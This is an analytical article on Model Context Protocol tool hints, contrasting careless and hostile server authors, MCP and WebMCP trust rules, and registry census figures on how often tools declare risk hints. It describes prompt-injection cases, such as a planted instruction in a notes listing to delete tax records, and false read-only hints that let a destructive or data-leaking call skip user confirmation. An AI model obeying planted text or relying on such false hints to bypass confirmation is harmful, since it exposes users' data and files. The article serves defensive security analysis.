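# Self-declared risk hints from careless and malicious tool server authors

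## Tool hints and the two kinds of author who get them wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that can look up a calendar entry, query a database or delete a file. Many tools come from tool servers, which are programs that outside developers write to offer tools to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and anyone can publish a server for it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026.

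A server can attach hints to each of its tools. A hint is a field in which the server's author describes how the tool behaves, for instance that it only reads data. The MCP term is "tool annotation". The protocol does not check hints against the tool's code, so they can be wrong. Some authors get their hints wrong because they are careless and others because they want to do harm, and how useful hints seem depends greatly on which kind of author one has in mind.

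### From the model to the server

The user works in a host, such as a coding assistant or chat application. The host runs the model and forwards its tool calls to the server, so the model and the server never exchange messages directly.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how a host and a server exchange messages about tools. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool with its name, a description, a schema of the inputs it accepts and, optionally, the hints. The host passes the descriptions to the model. When the user asks the agent to delete an old note, the model picks a tool and writes the arguments. This is only a request, so nothing has happened outside the host yet. The host then sends the server a `tools/call` message, and the server runs its code and returns the result, which the host passes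 to the model.

The host can pause the call just before sending that message and show the user a confirmation prompt. If the user declines, the server never receives the request. The server can also ask the user a question after the call arrives, through a mechanism MCP calls elicitation. But the question has to pass through the host, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, point out that if the host does not relay such questions, the server must decide on its own. The specification does not settle whether the server should go ahead or refuse in that case.

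Hints mainly help a host decide when to ask a person to approve a tool call. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it lets the host choose when to ask. A host that doesn't ask about every call needs a basis for choosing, and hints are the basis MCP offers.

### The four hints

Yao and colleagues built a small test server with a tool named `delete_note`, which removes an entry from a list of notes. With all four hints filled in, the entry for such a tool could look like this:

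```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Delete the note with the given title",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "title": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["title"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

A March 2026 post on the official Model Context Protocol blog pairs each hint with a decision that a host can base on it:

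| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if left out | Decision for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt? |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Show a warning before the call? |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry automatically after a failure? |
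| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Treat the output as suspect? |

The third column lists the cautious defaults. A tool without hints is treated as one that writes, destroys, cannot safely run twice and reaches outside systems. In the Model Context Protocol schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, so a single `readOnlyHint: true` makes both irrelevant.

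The last hint matters after the call as well as before it because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The model may follow them because it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's.

Even an honest author can find these four fields hard to fill in correctly. Nuxt, a web framework, documents the same four values for a tool that deletes a user account by its ID. They are clearly right for that tool, since deleting the same account twice has the same effect as deleting it once. The `delete_note` tool, however, takes a title. If two notes share a title and each call deletes the first match, a retry deletes the second note too, so `idempotentHint: true` is wrong.

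### Which errors remove a protection

Suppose a host follows the cautious defaults strictly and asks the user before every call unless the hints declare the tool safe. If a harmless `list_notes` tool has no hints because its author left them out, the host treats it as destructive and asks the user to approve a call that could have gone through. An overcautious hint, such as `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that only adds notes, has much the same effect.

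A false reassurance is a hint that makes a tool look safer than it is. If `delete_note` is marked `readOnlyHint: true`, the host calls it without asking the user, and the note is deleted before the user knows about it.

This host already asks for confirmation when a tool has no hints, so a missing or overcautious hint leaves the prompt in place. A dangerous call gets past the prompt only if the server sends a non-default value that falsely marks the tool as safe. Nuri (2025) likewise points out in *MCP Tool Annotations* that where a host applies the defaults, a missing hint can add needless prompts but cannot hide a danger.

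Not every host treats a missing hint as a sign of risk. Nuri notes that the code editor VS Code offers a review of an open-world tool's output only when `openWorldHint` is explicitly true, so a missing hint has the same effect as `false`. A host that asked for confirmation only when `destructiveHint` was explicitly true would have the same flaw with worse consequences, because it would treat a tool as safe if the author forgot the field.

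Needless prompts also wear down the user's attention. A user who has approved thirty harmless calls in a row may well approve the thirty-first without reading it, but still gets the chance to say no.

### Careless and hostile authors

Either a careless author or a hostile one might put `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes things. The careless author means no harm but omits, copies or misjudges hints, while the hostile author picks whatever hints help harm the user. The host receives the same JSON from both, and it is poor evidence of intent. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of the hints on 98,291 tools, warns that the presence of a field is little evidence that anyone chose it. Nuri gives examples from MCP's programming libraries. The Go library always sends two of the four hints, whether or not the author set them. Version 1 of the Python library accepts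 `read_only_hint`, a spelling that hosts do not recognise, without raising an error, so an author can fill in every field correctly and still publish a tool with no usable hints.

Careless authors are common. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) describes such authors among developers of browser add-ons. They are well-intentioned but often not security experts, and they are likely to write code that others can exploit. Kraishan ran a pattern-based scanner over the source code of 14,353 MCP servers, and it flagged at least one problem in 15.2% of them. It flagged severe weaknesses in 11.1%, or roughly 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Most of these servers were open to the network without proper access controls, which Kraishan attributes largely to the defaults in server templates. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*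 (2026) also reports widespread mismatches between descriptions and code across 2,214 servers.

Hostile authors appear to be rare, though nobody has a firm count. Kraishan's scanner also looked for tool poisoning, meaning instructions to the model hidden in a tool's name or description, and found none, which puts the upper bound at 0.027% of servers. That bound covers only overt poisoning, because the scanner would miss disguised instructions and a server with a clean description and a false hint would not count as poisoned. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found 833 vulnerable servers across four registries and only 18 with suspicious tool metadata. They attributed five of the 18 to authors who did not realise that mentioning other tools in a description could lead a model to call the wrong one.

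A share of servers also doesn't measure the share of users affected. The median server in Kraishan's census has one star on GitHub, so many of the careless authors may have hardly any users to harm. A hostile author, however, tries to get people to install the tool. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, assumes that an attacker writes a tool's name and description to look useful for that reason.

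Careless and malicious authors' errors differ in kind as well as in number. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes programs that must survive random faults ("Murphy's computer") from programs that must survive an intelligent adversary, for which Schneier borrows the title of Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*. Careless errors are closer to random faults. They aren't strictly random, since an author who copies a template repeats the same wrong value on every tool, but they aren't targeted, and they affect harmless tools as readily as dangerous ones. A malicious author deliberately marks the harmful tool as safe.

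Suppose a host begins to skip the prompt for tools with `readOnlyHint: true`. Careless authors carry on as before, and most never learn of the rule. A hostile author reads the rule and sets the field. If the host then also requires `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`, the hostile author adds two more lines to set those too. A hostile author can also wait until after installation to change the hints. MCP lets a server announce that its tool list has changed, after which the host can fetch a new one, so next month's hints may differ from those the user saw at installation. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, so the registry can't be used to detect the change. An error rate measured on today's hints may therefore remain accurate for careless authors after a host changes its rule, but it will change for hostile authors because they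 set their hints in response to the rule.

Careless authors also correct their errors when someone tells them. The MCP project maintains an example server called Everything, which developers consult as a model, and for a long time only one of its 18 tools had hints. In January 2026, a contributor proposed hints for all 18 in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026). The project took until May to merge the change, though it was only a few lines per tool. A hostile author has no reason to act on a report like this and can publish the server again under another name. Better documentation and automatic checks in the libraries would likewise help careless authors but not stop hostile ones.

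### The case for using hints and the case against

The argument for hints starts from the ordinary situation, in which the server's author is honest and the danger comes from the model's mistakes or someone else's text. Yao and colleagues tested such a situation by having a user ask the agent to list the notes and delete the one titled "old draft". The harmless `list_notes` tool returned the titles together with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. If the host never asks for approval, the model determines whether the tax records are deleted. If the host asks about every call, the user sees the second deletion, but as one more prompt in a long series. With a truthful `readOnlyHint: true` on `list_notes`, the host can allow that call without asking and prompt only for the deletions, so the user has a fair chance of noticing the one for the tax records. The protection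 comes from the host, because the hint does nothing to make the model resist the planted text, as the MCP blog stresses.

Supporters can add that a host can act on some hints without trusting the server's author. If a stranger's server declares `destructiveHint: true`, a host that acts on it risks at most a needless prompt. A company that runs its own internal servers also has good reason to rely on their hints.

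Opponents focus on the decision to skip a prompt, the one case where believing a hint matters. A hostile author benefits from a hint that relaxes the host's caution, and false hints are easy to write, so hosts that trust reassuring hints will end up trusting some malicious servers. High average accuracy doesn't remove this risk. Even if 99 read-only hints in 100 are true, the remaining one may be deliberately false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, says that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

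One reply is that a false hint adds little to what a hostile author can already do, because the prompt was never much of a defence against the person who wrote the tool. Such an author can put a deletion inside a tool named `list_notes`, and a user who sees a prompt for `list_notes` will approve it. A server on the user's own machine may not even need its tools to be called because, as Kraishan notes, its code runs with the user's credentials and access to the user's files.

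That reply seems inadequate for remote servers. A remote server has no access to the user's files and gets only what the model sends it, so the specification recommends that hosts show a tool's inputs to the user before the call to keep private data from leaking. If the model is about to send the text of a tax return as the search term to a tool described as searching notes, the user could see this in the prompt, but a false `readOnlyHint: true` removes the prompt.

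## How MCP and WebMCP decided to treat hints from unknown authors

The people who added hints to MCP argued about dishonest authors before the first hint shipped. They settled on a rule, unchanged since March 2025, that hosts may rely on hints only from servers they trust. The rule doesn't specify how a host should recognise a trusted server, and it does little about honest authors who fill in a field wrongly. WebMCP, a newer proposal that lets any website offer tools to an agent in the browser, has the same problem, with less evidence about which sites to trust because users don't install websites.

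### The 2025 review

MCP added its hints in the specification revision of 26 March 2025, after they were proposed in pull request 185. *MCP Tool Annotations: What They Are, Why They Matter, and What's Coming Next* (Dumbris, 2026) credits the pull request to Basil Hosmer of Anthropic. The official blog post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) quotes two remarks from its review.

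One came from Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, who thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer, the proposal's own author, argued that hosts should ignore all hints from untrusted servers, even `title`, a display name in the same block of fields.

A host loses less by following Hosmer's rule than it might seem. Under the cautious defaults, a host already assumes the worst about a tool without hints, so ignoring an unknown author's hints just means treating that author's tools as if they had none. A host that applies the defaults strictly loses only the four reassuring values, which are exactly the ones a hostile author would send: `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. But the rule also discards accurate hints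 from honest authors. If an unknown author correctly marks a weather lookup as read-only, users still have to approve every call.

The rule also discards warnings such as `destructiveHint: true`, which a host can safely act on no matter who sent them. A host can let an untrusted hint make it more careful but not less, which partly answers Spahr-Summers.

The specification ended up between the two positions. It calls every field a hint, requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each host choose how far to rely on them, depending on which server sent them. The official programming libraries are closer to Hosmer's position. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for TypeScript programmers, repeats the C# page's rule against basing decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Taken literally, that rule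 would prevent a host from acting on an untrusted server's hint even when the hint is a warning.

### What makes a server trusted

The compromise depends on what "trusted" means, and each host has to decide that for itself. A user might trust a server because a friend recommended it, while a company might trust only servers its own staff wrote. Their hosts could both follow the specification and still treat the same false hint in opposite ways.

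It is also unclear what the host should trust the server's author to do. Trusting someone's intentions is different from trusting them to fill in four fields correctly. Suppose a colleague writes the company's `delete_note` tool and wrongly marks it `idempotentHint: true`. The company reasonably trusts the colleague, so its host retries the call after a network failure and deletes a second note with the same title. Nobody broke the rule, because it was meant for hostile authors and a careless colleague still counts as trusted. The TypeScript page warns that hints may not describe a tool faithfully, whoever wrote them, but this gives the host no way to know which of a trusted server's hints to doubt.

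Even a host with a clear policy needs to know which server it is dealing with. Servers supply their own names. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, these names may not be unique, and hosts should not rely on them to tell servers apart. A host therefore needs to identify a server by something the server did not write, such as a remote server's web address. Proxies make this harder because they can combine tools from several servers into one list. A host that trusts a proxy may then trust the hints of every server behind it, including ones the user has never heard of.

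### The maintainers' view a year later

By March 2026, Hungerford and colleagues had identified four uses for hints under this compromise. A host can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, to treat a company's internal servers differently from a stranger's, to help users understand what a tool does, and to inform a policy engine, which is software that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". They also warn that a server can supply false hints, so anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can reach.

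Hungerford and colleagues write in the post that, in practice, most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. Since a host normally reads hints only from installed servers, this leaves no untrusted servers for the rule to apply to. A hostile author has to get the server installed in any case, and under this practice the host then trusts its hints too.

The post then offers five questions for judging proposed hints. Two apply directly to dishonest and mistaken authors: whether a hint is useful only if it is trusted, and whether the proposal is a hint or a contract.

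Hungerford and colleagues consider a `title` useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. They say a host can't act on `readOnlyHint` from such a server, because it should skip a prompt only if it believes the hint. They are right about titles from careless authors, but a hostile author can give a deletion tool the title "View notes", and if the host shows that title in the confirmation prompt, the user approves the deletion. Hosmer therefore had good reason to include titles. Hungerford and colleagues also treat both values of `readOnlyHint` alike, although only `true` would give a host reason to skip a prompt.

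The second test is whether a proposal's value depends on the declaration being true. If it does, Hungerford and colleagues think the proposal is really a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. In their view, hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers set them incorrectly.

That is a sensible standard for careless authors. If a few honest authors mislabel their tools, a host that skips prompts for read-only tools will occasionally let through a change that needed one, but the time saved may justify that when users can undo the change. The tradeoff looks much worse with a hostile author, because the mislabeled tool is the one that does the damage. Skipping a prompt because of `readOnlyHint: true` can therefore meet the standard or fail it, depending on whether the author is careless or hostile. The post doesn't say which kind of author to assume,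 and skipping the prompt is its own example of what the hint is for.

Neither test separates careless authors from hostile ones, then. They sort fields and uses of fields. Going through the four reassuring values one at a time gives a more useful result, because the two kinds of author do not pose the same danger in each:

| Reassuring value | If a careless author is wrong | What a hostile author gains |
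|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | A change goes through without a prompt | The tool runs and receives its inputs with nobody looking |
| `destructiveHint: false` | A deletion gets an ordinary prompt, or none | The same, for a tool chosen to do damage |
| `idempotentHint: true` | A retry repeats a payment or deletion | Little, since the server can repeat the action itself |
| `openWorldHint: false` | Text that a third party planted gets less scrutiny | The server's own planted text gets less scrutiny |

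The third row, `idempotentHint`, is the exception. A hostile payment server can charge the card twice after a single call, but an honest one with a wrong `idempotentHint` causes harm only if the host retries. For this hint, a host should therefore worry mostly about whether the author was competent. Asking whether the server is "trusted" in the usual sense helps very little.

Another of the five questions is whether `_meta`, a general field for extra data that anyone can define, could do the job instead. Hungerford and colleagues recommend it where the same organisation runs both the host and the server, which is where trust is easiest to establish. A standard hint is most needed when an off-the-shelf host connects to a server that the host's makers know nothing about, but that is also when there is the least reason to trust it. Companies that connect a commercial host to their own servers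 fall between these two cases, which may explain why enterprise users want more hints. The other camp in the post, developers of autonomous agents, sees confirmation prompts as friction and prefers sandboxes.

GitHub's server uses hints in a way that avoids the trust problem. Its read-only mode offers the agent only tools with a read-only hint, and about 17% of users turn it on. GitHub wrote the tools, the hints and the filter, so a user who already trusts GitHub with a code repository takes on little extra risk of deliberate harm by trusting its hints too. GitHub could still mislabel a tool by accident.

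### New proposals and the July 2026 revision

Much of the pressure for more hints comes from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Hungerford and colleagues cite a demonstration that used a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The attacker wrote the calendar event, so the calendar server's author could still be honest, and honest hints could help a host notice the dangerous combination.

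The existing hints poorly describe the combination of reading sensitive data, reading untrusted text and sending data out. As Dumbris points out, none of them marks a tool that reads sensitive data, and `openWorldHint` covers both of the other two, which are different risks. In a March 2026 discussion, MCP contributors suggested a `sensitiveHint` for tools that read sensitive data and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out. They also suggested a `reversibleHint`, since moving a file to the bin is less serious than erasing it. Narrower hints like these might help a careless author who doesn't know what "open world" means. But a hostile author can set them falsely just as easily, and one false hint is enough to hide one of the three parts from a host that looks for all of them.

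Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. Five SEPs on hints or closely related features were open in March 2026:

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 | On the interest group's initial agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft | Yes |
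| SEP-1984 | Governance and user experience | Draft | Yes |

Spahr-Summers's question applies directly to `trustedHint`. If a server sets this field to vouch for its own tool, as the name suggests, a host would have to trust the server before it could believe the field, because a hostile author would set it to true. `unsafeOutputHint` is easier to defend if it does what its name suggests, because a host that believed a false warning would only be more careful than necessary.

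SEP-1913 would go further and label the results that tools return as well as the tools themselves. These labels would follow the data through the session. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the proposal in response to gaps that their companies found when running MCP in production. By Dumbris's account, when a result with sensitivity level *r* arrives in a session at level *s*, the session moves to max(*s*, *r*), so its level can never fall. Likewise, a true-or-false label stays on once any result turns it on.

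This rule prevents a hostile server from cancelling another server's warning. If an honest payroll server labels its result as highly sensitive and a hostile notes server then labels its own result as harmless, the session stays highly sensitive. But the hostile server can still leave the warning off its own results, and its planted text then enters the session without a warning. A careless server that forgets its labels creates the same gap.

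SEP-1984 would add a broader set of hints. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner reviewed an early draft and could not see how a host would behave differently after reading them. This objection applies to honest and dishonest authors alike, because a hint that doesn't change what a host does has little value even when it is true.

The project set up the Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider these proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Morrow and Reichel as facilitators and lists eight members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group can only recommend changes. Its initial agenda also includes SEP-1862, on checks before a tool call, and SEP-2417, on which models a tool prefers. `trustedHint` is not on the agenda, but the charter says the agenda is not exhaustive, so the omission doesn't amount to a rejection.

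Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes in the specification revision of 28 July 2026, and none concerns the hints or the rule about trusted servers. The interest group's Model Context Protocol charter lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. It also lists an open question about how hints should interact with trust and human approval. Spahr-Summers had asked more or less the same question in the original review.

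A server can still show reviewers safer tools than users get, even though the revision bars it from varying its tool list from one connection to the next. The list is allowed to depend on the account making the request, and a hostile author has no reason to obey the ban.

### The `finalizeCart` example

WebMCP brings the same problem to the open web. *WebMCP*, a Web Machine Learning Community Group draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, describes how a web page can offer JavaScript functions to an agent as tools. The page then acts much like an MCP server, with the tools' code running in the page. A user who follows a link to an unfamiliar shop may therefore expose the agent to tools from an author nobody has vetted. Because the user hasn't installed these tools, they lack even the weak sign of trust that MCP hosts take from installation.

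In the November 2025 slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) of Microsoft describes a shop that offers a tool named `finalizeCart`. The name could mean "review what is in the cart" or "complete the purchase". A user asks to see the final cart, the agent calls the tool expecting to review the cart, and the shop places the order. Huang assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser and may hold payment information, so the order could easily go through.

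The slides then turn to who is responsible for the mistake. One could blame the agent for failing to infer what the tool did. One could also expect the shop to choose clear names and test them with different agents and languages, though the shop might reply that the agent misread a perfectly good name. According to a note on the slide, this was "not really" a security concern.

That judgement is defensible for the case on the slide, because the shop hasn't lied and a better name would fix the problem. But the slide's heading, "Misrepresentation of intent", also covers worse cases. Suppose the shop adds `readOnlyHint: true` to a `finalizeCart` tool that places orders. It might do this carelessly, by copying a template. It might also do it knowingly, because customers sometimes abandon their carts when they see a confirmation prompt. The shop would then be an expedient author, one who means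 no harm but declares a tool safer than it is to avoid prompts. A fraudulent shop would set the same field to take the customer's money. Clearer naming guidelines would help only in the careless case.

The WebMCP group had already acknowledged the wider problem. On 4 November 2025, Jones (2025) quoted its document as stating that nothing guarantees a tool's declared intent will match its actual behaviour. Jones considered this the central problem and wanted a separate layer to test the intent against the results, fearing that an agent might otherwise order goods on the user's credit card. Jones blamed generative AI's tendency to make things up, but the quoted sentence also covers cases where the model reads the declaration correctly and the site's code does something else. Checking the result of a purchase would also reveal a mistake only after the shop had taken the order.

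A lying shop is arguably still not much of a problem for WebMCP in particular, because a dishonest shop that holds a customer's card details can charge the card without any agent calling a tool. The false hint gives the shop a more convenient excuse, since the agent did technically request the purchase, but little new power over the card.

The agent does give the shop a new way to get information it doesn't already have. Huang gives the example of a dress shop whose search tool asks for size and price, and of a second version that also asks for age, location and whether the user is pregnant. An agent that knows these things from elsewhere may fill them in. The second tool could be read-only, so `readOnlyHint: true` would be accurate. But a host that skips prompts for read-only tools would then skip the one in which the user might have noticed the question about pregnancy, and private data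 could leak even though the hint was true.

A month later, the group had begun to respond. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), the minutes of its 11 December meeting, records that Huang's initial security document had been added and that the group wanted a threat model, an account of who might attack and how, before deciding the browser's role in asking for consent. An open issue proposed hints for tools' side effects. Huang observed that pages mostly register tools dynamically, which leaves no way to check them. The members also discussed what a malicious site could do if its own wording appeared in a browser prompt. A user who sees "View cart" in an official-looking window may trust the words more than they should.

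### Chrome's advice to agent developers

In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) advised people who build browser agents to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. It also advised having agents ask the user for confirmation as needed.

This handles Huang's original example well. The name `finalizeCart` doesn't make it clear that the tool only reads, so a cautious agent assumes it might place an order and asks first, which gives the careless shop's customer a chance to say no. But if the shop adds `readOnlyHint: true`, the tool is clearly labeled read-only, and the agent may proceed without asking.

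Chrome's rule is looser than MCP's in one respect. The MCP specification makes believing a hint conditional on trusting the server, but Chrome's advice about `readOnlyHint` has no such condition. Chrome also accepts a plain-language description as grounds for the agent to be less cautious, even though the same page warns that sites may hide instructions to the agent in tool names and descriptions. A hostile shop could leave the hint out and write "Shows the contents of your cart" instead, and the agent's model would have to decide whether that was clear enough.

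The page recommends several other defences, but they offer limited protection against a false description. One is a classifier that scans tool descriptions for planted instructions, but "Shows the contents of your cart" contains none. Another is a critic, a second model that compares the user's request with the tool's name and arguments before the call goes out. The shop chooses the tool's name, so if the user asks to see the final cart and the tool is called `finalizeCart`, the critic may well approve the call. Restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task keeps unrelated attackers away, but it doesn't exclude the shop, because the user wants to buy something there.

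Hints that add caution are more useful. Chrome's `untrustedContentHint` lets a site mark a tool whose output includes text from other people, such as product reviews. This helps because an honest site may carry text from a hostile reviewer. Chrome recommends spotlighting such output, which means marking it off so that the model treats it as data, not instructions. Chrome's sample instruction for the model goes further and classifies everything that WebMCP returns as untrusted. An agent that follows the sample still protects the user when a careless site forgets the hint, unlike one that marks off only labelled output.

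By 1 September 2026 the team had added `consequentialHint` to its advice for site owners. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends it for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation. The June version of the page had only `untrustedContentHint` and `readOnlyHint`. An honest shop can now remove the ambiguity Huang described by marking `finalizeCart` as consequential.

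The new hint is useful if agents treat it as a reason to add a warning to the ordinary prompt. But an agent that prompts the user before every change will do so for adding a dress to the cart, changing its colour and applying a discount code, so its developers may decide to prompt only for actions marked as consequential. The agent would then place an order without a prompt if a shop forgot to set `consequentialHint` on `finalizeCart`, or if a dishonest shop deliberately left it out.

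WebMCP's rules may still change. In June 2026 the WebMCP group decided to ask W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups for a wide review, and it was also moving the proposal from a community group to a working group (W3C, 2026).

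## What authors declare in the MCP registry

Many tool server authors declare no risk hints for their tools. Three 2026 studies of real servers found that 26.0% to 82.5% of tools had none, depending on which servers they covered. The lowest figure is misleading because nearly half the tools in that sample come from one publisher.

### Remote servers

That figure comes from a census in Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They took a snapshot of MCP's public registry on 27 July 2026, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded the 9,454 that offered no remote address, because checking those would have meant running strangers' code. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234. Of those, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. They then recorded the four hints on 98,291 tools,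 counting an explicit `false` separately from a missing hint.

At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools, and all four appear on 61.7%, but a single publisher, Pipeworx, raises both figures considerably. It supplies 1,274 of the servers and 44,227 of the tools (45.0% of all tools), and every one of its tools has all four hints. Without Pipeworx, only 52.8% of tools have any hint and 30.3% have all four. If Pipeworx had left its hints out, about 29% of all tools would have had any.

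Pipeworx has the same effect on the hint values. Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, and 66 of the 81 possible combinations occur. The most common, on 39.9% of tools, is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which Trofimov and Novikov identify as Pipeworx's template. Without Pipeworx's tools, that combination's share falls to 7.3%, and the most common pattern is no hints at all, on 47.2% of tools.

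### Why so few tools declare a destructive action

`destructiveHint`, the hint most directly about damage, appears on 65.8% of tools in the census. On 52.8% of tools, it accompanies `readOnlyHint: true`, which makes it irrelevant. It is therefore relevant on only 12.9% of tools, after rounding: 3.1% declare a destructive action, and 9.8% declare that they make only non-destructive changes. Excluding Pipeworx has little effect, changing the 12.9% to 11.7% and the 3.1% to 3.2%.

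The 3.1% is a count of warnings, so it is a poor estimate of how many tools can do damage. Yao and colleagues read the source code of a sample of registry servers and estimated that about 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor their own confirmation step. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%, but even at the low end, many destructive tools would lack both.

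For every tool that declares a destructive action, the census contains about eight with no hints, or about fifteen excluding Pipeworx. A host that follows the cautious defaults prompts the user for all of these tools. Unless the host shows which tools carry an explicit warning, the prompt for a `delete_account` tool that an honest author marked as destructive looks the same as the prompt for a weather lookup whose author forgot the hints.

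### Local servers

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) examined some of the servers that Trofimov and Novikov had left out. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own machine and were published through npm, a package registry for JavaScript. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. The working servers listed 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints.

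Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and the other 122 had none. If authors were forgetting hints one tool at a time, a server with eight tools, the median in this sample, would almost always have hints on some tools and not on others. It seems more likely that most authors whose servers had no hints didn't know about them, decided against them, or started from a template without them.

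Mixed servers do exist, and MCP's example server, Everything, is one. Afsar's result implies, with 95% confidence, that they make up at most 1.53% of this population. However, an earlier run found four among 214, and Afsar doesn't explain the difference.

In the census, 26.0% of tools had no hints, compared with 58.8% here. Pipeworx accounts for 21 of the roughly 33 percentage points of difference. The other 12 may reflect a real difference between remote servers and local packages, but they could also be partly due to chance. One server in Afsar's sample lists 300 tools, nearly 11% of the total, and because each server had hints on all its tools or none, that server alone could have moved the result by nearly 11 points. Counting servers instead of tools avoids this problem, and 63% of servers with tools had no hints.

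### Popular servers

The evidence is mixed on whether popular servers declare hints more often. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ranked GitHub projects by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 MCP servers. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools on these servers had hints. Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 16 of which worked, and found fewer tools without hints than in the random draw.

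| Sample | Servers | Tools | Tools without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random local | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar, hand-picked | 16 | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, popular on GitHub | 100 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Sixteen servers are too few to settle this. Shi and colleagues may also have collected their data earlier, since they searched for known vulnerabilities in February 2026. They also excluded servers that generate their tool definitions at runtime. None of these samples represents all MCP servers, so the table doesn't give an overall rate.

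### Omitted, copied and generated hints

Carelessness is the most natural explanation for missing hints, given the rest of Shi and colleagues' data. All 1,856 tools had the three MCP-required fields that the researchers checked: a name, a description and an input schema. Hints were the most common optional field, on 325 tools, while 234 tools described their output, 160 had a display title and none had an icon. Authors who leave out hints mostly seem to leave out whatever they can, which doesn't look like an attempt to hide dangerous tools.

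Authors can also fill in hints carelessly, especially when many tools share a template. *Open Notify*, a page in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes a Pipeworx server that tracks the International Space Station and also offers the publisher's general tools for company research, betting markets and stored memories. Most of the tools are labelled read-only and idempotent, but `forget`, which deletes a stored memory, is labelled destructive, so Pipeworx evidently didn't give every tool the same four values.

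Even so, the idempotent label on the `ai_visibility_check` tool is doubtful. The tool queries language models for information about a brand, and it can send paid queries to Anthropic with the user's API key. The label marks repeated calls as harmless, but a retry could charge the user twice. An honest author could easily miss this, and a shared template would copy the mistake to every server that includes the tool.

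A template can also add hints to a whole collection of servers. In July, Trofimov and Novikov found all four hints on every Pipeworx tool. Glama's *httpcat* describes a Pipeworx server for cat pictures that has the same `forget` tool without hints, but the listing may be older than the template.

Some frameworks fill in hints without the author's input. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, infers them from a tool's name. It marks a tool called `config.set` as idempotent and one called `session.create` as closed-world. If `session.create` opens a session with an outside company's service, the closed-world hint is wrong, and the author may never have seen it. StackOne, which sells connectors to business software, derives its hints from a list of each action's effects, so any action that deletes something gets `destructiveHint: true`. It never guesses `idempotentHint`, because the type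 of web request doesn't reliably show whether repeating it is safe.

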